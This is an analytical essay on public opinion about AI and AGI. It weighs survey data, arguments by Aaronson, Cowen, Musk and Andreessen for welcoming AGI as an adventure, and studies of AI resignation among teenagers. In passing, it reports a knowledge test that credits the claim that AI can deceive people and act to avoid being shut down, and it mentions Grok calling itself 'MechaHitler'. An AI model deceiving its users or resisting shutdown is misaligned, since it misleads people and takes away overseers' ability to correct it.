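The survey's figures on political action bear on whether excitement makes people less likely to act. In the previous year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter had contacted their member of parliament. Among Market Optimists, 45% had taken no political action. Stone concludes that supporters of regulation are more energised than its opponents.

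The comparison is weaker than it looks. If 57% of Alarmed Populists signed a petition, at most 43% did nothing, which could be slightly or far below the Market Optimists' 45%. The petitions could also have been about anything, from hospitals to Gaza. And the Uncertain Middle, who are not especially excited, were less active than the Market Optimists, with 53% doing nothing. Inactivity seems to go with having no clear opinion at least as much as with enthusiasm.

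Distrust of the government did not stop people from acting either. In the whole sample, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Hardly any Alarmed Populists trusted the government to control AI, but most of them signed petitions. Signing a petition takes only a minute, though, and people may do it to express anger without expecting it to work.

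### Excitement around the world

People in Britain and the United States are unusually gloomy about AI. In the 2025 AI Monitor survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 53% said AI products made them excited and 52% said they made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. People in North America and most of Europe were less excited and more nervous.

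Excitement and nervousness often rose together. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year while excitement rose by two. Worldwide, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks grew from 52% to 59% between 2022 and 2025, and nervousness also grew over that period. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, based on a survey in 47 countries, reports that 68% of people were optimistic and 61% worried, so at least 29% were both.

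Trust in government may explain part of the difference between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in the AI Monitor, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. People can look forward to a powerful technology more easily if they expect competent supervision. But trust in government and hopes for AI could both come from recent economic growth, and comparing two countries isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

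Some of the gap may also come from who answers. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach young, urban and educated people, who are more excited in Britain too. The Melbourne survey found that differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar pattern within countries. In about half of the 25 it surveyed, less educated people were more often mainly concerned, and in many of them so were people who spent less time online.

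### Experts are more hopeful

AI researchers are much more optimistic than the public. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to 1,013 experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at AI conferences. Stanford HAI sets out the shares expecting a positive effect over the next 20 years:

| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
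| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Although experts are calmer than the public about AI, they consistently predicted much faster progress in a separate forecasting project with 68 questions. They were also less likely to expect job losses, with 39% foreseeing fewer jobs in 20 years' time against 64% of the public.

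The experts' optimism is hard to interpret because they know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and many of them will benefit if it succeeds. A survey of nuclear engineers in 1960 would probably have found similar optimism about nuclear power. The AI experts were also little more optimistic than anyone else about AI's effect on elections, where knowing how a model works gives no special insight into how people will use it.

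### Does knowing more make people like AI less?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. Most people assume the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups to guess, between 64% and 74% of each group said that those who understand AI best would be keenest to use it, as did all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company.

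Study 1 compared countries, using the number of AI professionals, their skills and related measures as a proxy for knowledge. The others tested individuals with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions about AI. The correlations below are derived from the paper's test statistics. A negative correlation means people who knew less were more receptive.

| Study | Sample | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with knowledge |
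|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Views of AI products in an Ipsos survey | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 American students | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 American adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Views of AI products, as in Study 1 | −0.07 |
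| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. To them, a chatbot that tells a funny story appears to have a sense of humour, while someone who knows about training data sees a less mysterious process. In Study 5, people with lower scores agreed more with statements that, for example, AI seems like wizardry, and they reported more awe, including goosebumps. Scores had a correlation of about −0.21 with both measures.

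Study 7 tested this by randomly assigning 1,006 people to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for the human-seeming tasks, but 0.08 points higher for the others. This reversal is consistent with the idea that knowledge makes AI seem less magical but also shows people what it is good at.

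There is decent evidence that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but the link is modest. In Study 5, which comes closest to measuring opinions of AI in general, knowledge accounts for about half a percent of the variation. The large figure in Study 1 shrinks considerably after adjusting for countries' level of development, and a country can have many AI professionals without the rest of its population understanding AI. None of the studies changed how much participants knew, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would put them off it. Careless answering could also contribute to the link. People who click at random do badly on a test and give middling ratings, which look enthusiastic if attentive people mostly prefer a human. Tully and colleagues screened out many inattentive participants, but probably not all.

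The finding is also compatible with users being more excited, because people can use AI without understanding it. In Study 3, the people who knew less about AI reported using it more. In Study 5, people with low scores were more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete, which contradicts the idea that they are unconcerned about the dangers. As a group they felt more awe and more fear but were still slightly more willing to have AI in their lives, which somewhat resembles the adventure view.

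Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which used a different kind of knowledge test, complicates this picture. The consultancy asked 2,000 American adults what AI could already do and scored their answers. High scorers were more enthusiastic about some benefits of AI that matches human experts. For example, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, compared with 68% of low scorers. High scorers were also more worried about the risks. When asked about superhuman AI, 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers said possible human extinction was a good reason not to build it.

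Some of that is built into the test, which gives points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes those things has more reason to worry. Still, feeling knowledgeable seems to have a rather different effect from being knowledgeable. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who considered their knowledge advanced or expert, and 39% among both daily users and people with low test scores.

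This makes one of Stone's claims doubtful. *The UK AI Compass* argues that understanding AI doesn't reduce worry, based on an "AI Literacy Index" that it describes as a measure of demonstrated understanding. But according to its methodology section, people rated their own familiarity with nine aspects of AI, so the index measures confidence as much as knowledge.

### Excited people still want rules

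Many of the Americans most hopeful about AI still want more regulation, which suggests that excitement doesn't make people indifferent to risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports on a survey from February and March 2026 in which 7% expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive". Of this group, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 53% said about the right amount. Among people expecting a "very negative" effect, 83% said too little.

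Hopeful people are clearly less likely to want new rules, but hardly any of them can have chosen fewer rules than there are now. The hopeful group has only about 90 people, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower than 43%.

Heavy users are a larger group, and the results for them are firmer. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. That eight-point gap was much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two groups on whether AI would be good for the country. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. In Britain, even the Market Optimists overwhelmingly supported stronger government powers over AI.

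People can also see the same quality of AI as both appealing and dangerous. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least a quarter must therefore have agreed with both statements.

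So excited people are less alarmed, but most are not indifferent. Just over half of the most hopeful are content with the current rules. Whether excited people would put any effort into getting better rules is a separate question.

### Liking AI and wanting AGI

All the results so far concern AI in general, which to most people means chatbots and the software at work. In its autumn 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette described much more powerful systems to respondents before asking about them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, sponsored the poll.

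The poll defined "expert-level AI" as systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Both descriptions mentioned the controversy over building such systems, including the great benefits and serious risks.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% of adults wanted developers either to wait until they could show superhuman AI was safe and controllable or never to build it. Another 16% were ambivalent, and 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". For expert-level AI, 57% wanted developers to wait or never build it.

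Liking AI products is very different from wanting superhuman AI. In the same poll, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly. Even if every supporter of superhuman AI was among them, at least 30% of adults, or about two thirds of weekly users, used AI every week without supporting superhuman AI.

About half of the sample expected expert-level AI within two years, and two thirds expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually.

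But opposition depends a good deal on the options pollsters offer. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a September 2023 poll in which 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence altogether. In the Bryson Gillette poll, only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and most of the other opponents would accept it once it was safe. Because total opposition was nearly the same in both polls, many people who support a ban when offered one may want caution instead. The AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group that also commissioned the 2023 poll, found that most likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or a free-for-all.

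People also support policies that conflict with each other. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Such answers are not a reliable guide to the exact policies people want. A safer conclusion is that few Americans want companies to build superhuman AI under present conditions, and that convincing evidence of safety could win over a large group.

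In the Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey, 31% favoured developing high-level machine intelligence. Support may have fallen since then, though the 2018 survey did not include an option to wait for proof of safety, which probably explains much of the difference.

Roughly 16% of Americans at most hold the adventure view, if that view includes wanting companies to go ahead with superhuman AI before anyone has shown that it is safe. That is the share who were bought in to superhuman AI. Two thirds of them were men, 39% were under 35 and 22% worked in technology. Many probably had ordinary reasons, such as trusting companies or expecting to get richer.

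The poll asked about reasons for building superhuman AI. Solving major scientific problems (67%) and creating abundance (66%) were the most popular. The reasons that sound most like an adventure, exploring and colonising space (56%) and expanding human capabilities and consciousness (53%), came last. The poll didn't ask whether people would enjoy living through the arrival of superhuman AI.

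## The case for welcoming AGI as an adventure, 2023 to 2025

Since 2023, several prominent people have given reasons for welcoming advanced AI, or at least for wanting to see it arrive. Scott Aaronson wants to learn what it could tell us. Tyler Cowen thinks a quiet period of history is ending anyway, so we may as well get something out of it. Elon Musk would like to be around to watch. Marc Andreessen thinks building technology is heroic and slowing AI down kills people. Some of these are reasons to take a risk, while others could only console someone who can't avoid it.

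### Curiosity and the Faust parameter

Aaronson, a computer scientist who mostly studies quantum computing, also began working on safety at OpenAI in the summer of 2022. There he designed a statistical watermark to make AI-written text detectable. Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, code-named Sydney, that told a newspaper reporter it loved him, and people wrote to Aaronson to complain that OpenAI and its rivals were gambling with humanity's future. *Should GPT exist?*, his reply, gives "curiosity and wonder" as a central part of why he wanted such systems to exist.

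He pointed out that for a million years, only humans and their close relatives could hold an intelligent conversation. Now something else could, and he didn't understand how anyone stopped being fascinated for long enough to get angry. He imagined later models proving P≠NP and the Riemann hypothesis, both unsolved at the time, or explaining what came before the Big Bang.

Aaronson then estimated his own "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. (Faust is the scholar in German legend who sells his soul for knowledge.) He confessed that his "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

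As Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the 2% figure is the level of risk he would accept, though some readers took it for a forecast. He separately estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps likelier, that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

Aaronson's risk tolerance supports building AGI only if he also estimates that the risk is below it. One commenter on the first post disagreed with him about the size of the risk, arguing that nobody could reasonably put it below 30%, which is 15 times what Aaronson would accept. If the commenter is right, Aaronson should oppose building AGI by his own standard. He more or less grants this, writing that for anyone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity, nothing else is relevant.

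The parameter also implies a value for the answers. Call the value of learning them *V* and the loss from a catastrophe *L*, both measured against a world that carries on as it is. At the limit of what someone would accept, the 98% chance of gaining *V* exactly balances the 2% chance of losing *L*:

0.98 × *V* = 0.02 × *L*, so *L* = 49 × *V*.

On this simple reading, Aaronson values avoiding the catastrophe 49 times as much as learning the answers. Many people would put the ratio in the millions, and a few physicists might put it below 49.

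Real AI development is a worse bet than the one in the definition, because the answers aren't guaranteed. If survival brought only an even chance of learning them, the same values would support a limit of about 1%, which is below Aaronson's own forecast. Curiosity alone therefore doesn't justify his conclusion that AI research should proceed "with extreme caution", but he also has a second argument. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. If AI removed more of that danger than it added, building it would make people safer on balance. This argument is respectable, though AI built more slowly might help with those dangers just as well.

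### The same odds for everyone

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 2% chance of killing all of them amounts to 164 million expected deaths, roughly twice the toll of the Second World War. That figure is an average over many imagined repetitions of the bet. In any single repetition, there is a 98% chance that nobody dies and a 2% chance that everyone does.

Suppose a physicist could take the bet alone. She would have a 1-in-50 chance of dying, and if she survived, she would fully understand quantum gravity. Her friends might call her foolish, but most would agree that the decision was hers. Climbers have accepted worse odds to reach the summits of the most dangerous Himalayan peaks.

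Building AGI would commit everyone to the bet, whether or not they consent, including small children, people who would much rather have a malaria vaccine than a theory of quantum gravity, and people who would have accepted a 1% risk but not a 2% one. If all 8.2 billion people instead took the physicist's bet separately, about 164 million would die, about eight billion would survive, and later generations would follow. The shared bet has the same expected number of deaths, but it also has a 2% chance of leaving no survivors and no later generations.

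Even if most people are cautious, the capable developer most willing to take risks sets the risk for everybody. If nine companies would stop at a 1% risk but a tenth would continue until 10%, everybody would be exposed to a risk of up to 10%.

When people asked Aaronson who had given OpenAI and Google the right to release these systems, he answered that one could ask the same about the people who introduced the printing press, electricity, cars and the internet. He also asked by what right anyone would now take AI away. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants unanimous agreement, since that rule would have stopped the railways, and nobody consented to existing harms such as malaria either. But the early car makers did not think there was a 1-in-50 chance that cars would exterminate humanity. People usually expect some kind of public decision about a danger that large, and few Americans in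 the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted companies simply to press ahead.

His other defence was ChatGPT's safety record. As far as he knew in February 2023, it had killed nobody, and he suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until AI did a tiny fraction of the harm we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That test is sensible for harms that build up gradually but works badly for extinction, which might come without a rising death toll to warn us.

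### What waiting might cost

Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that delaying AI can also kill people. He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he continues, and he calls allowing those preventable deaths "a form of murder".

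About 60 million people die each year, or 0.73% of everyone alive. On the most generous assumption, that AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would still be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points. If AGI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough. Anyone who also cares whether future generations exist would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

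Andreessen's manifesto counts the people whom slower AI development would fail to save but leaves out the people whom a more dangerous AI might kill. His conclusion would still follow if delay made AGI no safer at all. Some people believe that, but it needs a supporting argument, which calling the other side murderers doesn't provide.

His conclusion also depends on which AI gets delayed. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian MPs in November 2025 that the world could keep its chatbots, self-driving cars and AI drug-discovery tools, and that he wanted to stop only the race to build AI that exceeds people in every way (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025). If specialised tools can find most of the cures, stopping that race would lead to far fewer than 60 million deaths a year. But if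 the cures need something close to AGI, stopping it would also delay treatments for people such as cancer patients.

For an individual, the bet also depends on age. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the next year, and an 85-year-old has about a one-in-ten chance. If AGI would make both of them live for centuries, the 85-year-old could selfishly prefer AGI now unless a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. The 30-year-old should accept the delay for a cut of a tenth of a point. In the surveys enthusiasts tend to be young, though one would expect the old to be the keenest if the hope of a longer life were the main source of enthusiasm.

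Some people want AGI mainly because they think the world is in a bad state. In online discussions they list factory farming, mental illness, ageing, poverty and tedious jobs, and ask why anyone would be nostalgic for them. Someone who values the present less does have a little less to lose. But a bad world is a reason to improve it, and extinction would end everything else along with the suffering. People who are dissatisfied with their own lives also have no special right to gamble with the lives of people who enjoy theirs.

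### Taking the plunge

*There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) argues that Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical technological change at home. Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, says AI will bring such change and people will have to live in what he calls "moving" history. He expects many people to panic and the rest to be disoriented, but thinks the good will still considerably outweigh the bad. The essay is gloomier than the view attributed to him in these debates, that living through history is thrilling.

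Cowen's main example is the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution and also, he suggests, the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody at the time foresaw any of this, and we would still choose to have the press. Cowen concludes that nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions of doom, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

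One weakness here is that extinction could come about in many ways, not just through one specific scenario. Twenty independent routes with a 0.5% chance each would add up to nearly 10%. Agnosticism should also make Cowen less sure that the good will outweigh the bad. The printing press is a slightly unfair example, because only people whose ancestors survived a technology are around to judge it. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* also objected that even if it is impossible to say what nuclear power will do to society over a century, an engineer can still tell you that a particular reactor design is likely to melt down.

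The stronger part of the essay is about alternatives. Cowen argues that even if we have no idea whether AI will be safe, refusing it won't keep things calm, because the calm period is ending with or without AI. The question is then whether "we at least get something for our trouble". He says that if America waits, it may get a Chinese version of the same problem. He also sees no prospect of an international agreement when countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

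This is probably where Cowen and Bourgon disagree most. Bourgon told the MPs that one country slowing down alone would achieve little, and Cowen would say much the same. But Bourgon thinks governments could agree not to push certain frontiers, partly because they could control the extremely specialised chips and enormous data centres the race needs. If he is right about diplomacy, Cowen has left out the best option. People who share Cowen's view may find "we should take the plunge" quite reasonable without being at all thrilled.

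Cowen has stayed ambivalent about the experience itself. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) predict both an age of unprecedented flourishing and a crisis about what it is to be a person.

### Wanting to be there

Musk comes closest to the adventure view as people usually imagine it. When he introduced Grok 4, a chatbot made by his company xAI, in July 2025, he wondered aloud whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he thought it would most likely be good, but said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." He also called the pace of progress "a little terrifying".

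Musk was describing how he had reconciled himself to a bad outcome, and wanting to witness an event that is going to happen anyway is different from wanting it to happen. An astronomer who learns that a comet will hit the Earth might want to be awake for it, but she wouldn't steer it here. The remark is still uncomfortable because he made it while launching an AI model. Hetzner points out that only the day before, an earlier version of Grok had been attacking Jews online and calling itself "MechaHitler".

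Musk explained his view at greater length a year later in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. She reminded him that he used to sound worried when he gave a 10–20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. He said he still saw a risk but had decided to look on the bright side because he could see no way of stopping AI. He sometimes thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one, since the most likely outcome was incredible abundance. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," he said. He reasoned that the journey was what mattered, since the universe would end in a thin grey soup anyway.

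A risk of 10–20% is at least five times the maximum Aaronson would accept, and means 820 million to 1.64 billion expected deaths. Minton Beddoes asked whether Musk would board one of his own rockets with that chance of exploding. He answered that you can't do anything about it, but her point was presumably that a passenger can refuse to board.

Musk's account matters for the claim that treating AGI as an adventure makes people less likely to act, because in it he felt unable to stop AI before he started enjoying its development. He says he worried for years and stayed out of AI, then helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but that this only sped things up. He concluded that he could either be sad about it or join in, and he joined in. In Witte's model, this would be controlling one's fear after giving up on controlling the danger.

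This account also suits people who sell AI. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk describes going from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and the article observes that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". Musk sells AI and robots, so he has good reason to see them as unstoppable.

### Adventures need heroes

In his manifesto, Andreessen writes "We believe in adventure" and explains this as undertaking the hero's journey, mapping uncharted territory, conquering dragons and bringing the spoils home to one's community. He also endorses accelerationism by name. He believes people have always been the masters of technology and always will be.

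That last belief separates Andreessen from the strict adventure view, which accepts that AGI may be dangerous. In his account, the hero takes an active part and defeats the dragons. He urges readers to learn practical skills, join teams and build things, and the manifesto expresses more confidence in human action than most writing about AI safety does.

AGI might be an odd place to look for this kind of adventure, since it would explore and face dangers better than any human could. In 2023 Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI experts about the future of their field, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10–20%, and said she felt more distressed than that number alone would explain. Even if everyone survived, she expected to lose much of what she loved about the world: writing, explaining things, taking pride in skills, working out how to do things,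 and friendships in which people can be of use to each other. She didn't trust that whatever replaced these things would be good for people, or that any of the changes could be reversed.

If Grace is right, Aaronson's bet leaves out a large downside. He treats the 98% of cases without a catastrophe as today's world plus some wonderful answers, but many people might find that world empty. Curious people also get much of their pleasure from finding the answer themselves, and a machine that hands them the proof takes that pleasure away.

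People have replied that she underestimates how adaptable we are. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still love chess. Most of us already do nearly everything worse than somebody else and enjoy it anyway. Someone in 1800 might have dreaded the industrial revolution for similar reasons, but few people today would swap places with them. Others say they welcome the challenge as long as nobody dies. One person took the adventure view further and wanted to find out how much of the human mind is driven by fear, even if the answer proved fatal.

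The chess comparison covers only part of her list. Chess players can enjoy a game that produces nothing, but a doctor who loves being useful to her patients loses something when they no longer need her, and practicing medicine for recreation won't replace it. It is hard to know in advance how much people would miss being useful in this way. But the objection applies to anyone who wants to take part in an AGI adventure and not just watch it.

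### The missing mood

Bourgon complained to Canadian MPs of "a general missing mood" about where AI is going, according to openparliament.ca, which publishes the country's parliamentary proceedings. The phrase is slang for the absence of an emotion one would expect from people who believed what they were saying. Even setting aside the loss of human control, which also worries him, he said companies were planning to make all intellectual work economically redundant, possibly within a few years, and hardly anyone was reacting as if that were true.

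He seems to be criticizing indifference more than excitement, since enthusiasts at least react. Aaronson's friends in California's rationalist community, many of whom expect AI to be catastrophic, raised an objection that does apply to enthusiasts. They asked how he could defend OpenAI, and he asked whether they would prefer him to stop working on its safety. They told him to carry on as he was, and said they only wanted to know why he didn't "seem more sad and defeated" while doing it.

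Aaronson's answer was emotional. Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and fearing an alien mind because of its intelligence felt to him like joining them. He also doubts that a mind far beyond Einstein's would devote itself to a goal as pointless as making paperclips. (Yudkowsky once held a more extreme version of that belief but gave it up.) Aaronson seems to realise that his childhood is no evidence about what AGI will do. But his friends had no complaint about his actions, which suggests that people's mood is a poor guide to whether they are helping. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky also asked for a more sober mood than excitement, and he worried that excited people would do too much.

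### From fascination to doing nothing

There are several ways in which fascination with AGI could lead people to neglect its risks, and they need different evidence.

Spectators want to see what happens and get something out of it either way. If they think even a disaster would be worth seeing, preventing one matters less to them. Musk expressed this feeling in his remark at the launch of Grok 4, but he is a poor example of the behaviour because he builds AI. Wanting to watch can also be a reason to prevent extinction, which could be over quickly and would leave no one to watch. A spectator who thought about it would want to keep watching for as long as possible, though real spectators may not reason this way.

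Trusting that AGI will turn out well could more plausibly lead to inaction. People don't campaign against a danger they don't believe in, as Witte's model would predict, and the most hopeful Americans' weaker support for new AI rules fits this. But this inaction comes from confidence rather than excitement. Someone who expects AI to go well but finds it boring could be just as passive, while someone who is thrilled by AGI and thinks it could kill everyone has no such reason to relax. This argument therefore counts against Andreessen's kind of optimism more than against the adventure view.

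Some people enjoy the drama of doom itself. *Let's make AI way harder than it needs to be*, an opinion column in Cybernews, opens with the line "I love the thrill of thinking the world is about to end." It argues that doomsday claims about AI work like conspiracy theories, in that nobody can prove or disprove them. Readers might treat warnings of extinction like a horror film, exciting to discuss but requiring no action afterwards. Yet the column also raises concerns about power bills, lost jobs and AI agents that hack businesses, and suggests that it took the threat of an apocalypse to make people notice these problems. It is therefore anecdotal evidence both that people treat talk of doom as entertainment and that such talk draws their attention to other harms from AI.

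The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux have studied a related taste outside AI. They use the term "need for chaos" for a desire to tear down the existing order, often in the hope of gaining status. In their American surveys, people with a strong need for chaos were more willing to spread hostile political rumours. If such people welcome AGI because it might wreck everything, they will probably cause trouble, and it would be better if they did nothing. Their motive also differs from that of Aaronson and Cowen, who want more knowledge and growth.

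Sensation seeking is closer to the ordinary meaning of adventure. The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman defined it as an appetite for new and intense experiences and a willingness to take risks for them. Researchers mostly use it to explain risks people take with their own bodies or money, such as fast driving and gambling. It might help predict who finds AGI thrilling, but we can infer little from it about whether they would risk everyone else's safety. Thrill-seekers can also be careful, as many skydivers are when they check their parachutes.

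Enthusiasts who work on the risks are the best evidence against a simple link. Aaronson was fascinated by AI and went to work on making it safer. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he doubted the case for signing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but invited his readers to change his mind. Cowen tells people to go ahead with AI and has also funded research on aligning it with human interests. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk wanted leading companies to hold a safety call every few weeks and to inspect each other's models for a week or two before release. He thought they should start immediately, and that the government should step in only as a last resort.

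Musk's example is the least convincing of these. Several of his competitors already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and xAI was not a member when he made the suggestion. Building AI, even energetically, also doesn't count as engaging with its risks. That leaves Aaronson as a strong counterexample and Cowen as a decent one.

They are still weak evidence about the public. People who publish essays about AGI are unusually active, and someone whose fascination led them to sit back and watch would probably never have written one. An essay may also affect its readers differently from its writer. Cowen funds alignment research but tells readers not to be drawn into arguments about the details of AI risk, and a reader could easily follow that advice without supporting any research. Aaronson has the opposite worry, that calling every rude chatbot a dangerous failure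 will lead the public to dismiss AI safety, but neither he nor Cowen tested his hunch.

In all of these texts, people assert or imply a link between adventure and inaction without measuring it. Measuring it would mean asking the same people how thrilling they find AGI, how they expect it to turn out, whether they think anyone could change that outcome, and what they have done about it. Without the question about whether anyone could change the outcome, a researcher would count someone like Musk in 2026 as an adventurer and miss that, by his own account, he had decided nobody could stop AGI before he decided to enjoy it.

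## Helplessness and resignation, 2024 to mid-2026

Researchers described a feeling of helplessness towards technology companies several years before anyone applied the idea to AI. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) uses "digital resignation" for the state of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. The term excludes people who don't mind advertisers tracking them and people who think their privacy settings work.

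Draper and Turow call this resignation a rational response to surveillance. A man can spend an evening turning off trackers, but the shops he uses and the friends who upload their contact lists will still hand over information about him. If he gives up, he may have judged the situation correctly. This would help explain why people say they value privacy but do so little to protect it.

Draper and Turow also argue that routine corporate practices encourage this helplessness. People can therefore be right to feel helpless even when a company is partly responsible for the feeling. If a firm hides its opt-out behind six menus, users who expect to fail to opt out will mostly be right, but the firm could change that by moving the button.

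Another explanation is that people care only mildly about privacy. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,700 American adults, of whom 59% disagreed that technology companies give people enough control over their data. Yet only 33% would rather pay for services like Facebook and Gmail than let companies use their data, and 36% would not. Resigned people might answer this way because they doubt that paying would stop the tracking, but so might people who dislike tracking but like free email more. Researchers therefore have difficulty distinguishing resignation from mild concern, including in studies of AI.

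### Four pulls on German teenagers

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) extends the idea of resignation from privacy to AI. It draws on workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German pupils aged 15 to 18, on topics such as data protection, the stories people tell about AI, and software that predicts behaviour. The pupils repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and doubt that they could affect it, a mood that Siebold and colleagues call AI resignation.

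They trace the mood to four conflicts in the pupils' daily lives, which they call contradictory pulls. One is between enthusiasm for the technology and dependency on it. Most of the pupils liked their apps and chatbots, but one boy had noticed that he was never bored any more because he always picked up his phone and watched TikTok. "Like, what else am I supposed to do?" he said. A teenager who quits might lose touch with friends, but continuing to use the apps makes the dependency worse.

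Pupils can get answers to their schoolwork from ChatGPT with almost no effort, but they worry about what this does to their learning. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. Siebold and colleagues compare the pupils to relays that pass the teacher's question to the chatbot and its answer back to the teacher. But a pupil who refuses to use ChatGPT may fall behind classmates who use it.

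Pupils also repeatedly try to control themselves by locking their apps or setting screen-time limits, then switch the limits off and carry on. They usually blame their lack of willpower and rarely mention that companies design the apps to hold their attention.

The remaining conflict is between pupils' ambitions and a future that seems closed to them. One 11th-grader had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because they thought AI would probably be able to do the job soon. Pupils also knew that what they do online now could affect their prospects later.

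The would-be architect is a better example of resignation about AI itself than the TikTok and screen-time examples, which involve AI only because algorithms choose the videos. A teenager could have said much the same about those in 2019. The would-be architect's worry is also reasonable, because someone in the 11th grade in 2025 won't qualify until the 2030s, and nobody can promise that the work will still be there.

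This is a qualitative study in one country. The article doesn't give the number of pupils, and Siebold and colleagues did not measure what the pupils did afterwards. The workshops about AI narratives and prediction may have made the pupils gloomier, and teenagers in a group often echo one another. The quotations are decent evidence that some young people feel this way, but we can't infer how many do, or whether the resigned ones vote less or abandon their plans. The article also cites surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations, so if resignation about AI is common among them, it hasn't made them passive in general.

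Most of the pupils were keen users of AI, and many also felt powerless about it. An observer who missed the powerlessness could easily conclude that they did nothing about AI's risks because they enjoyed using it.

### Who gains from inevitability

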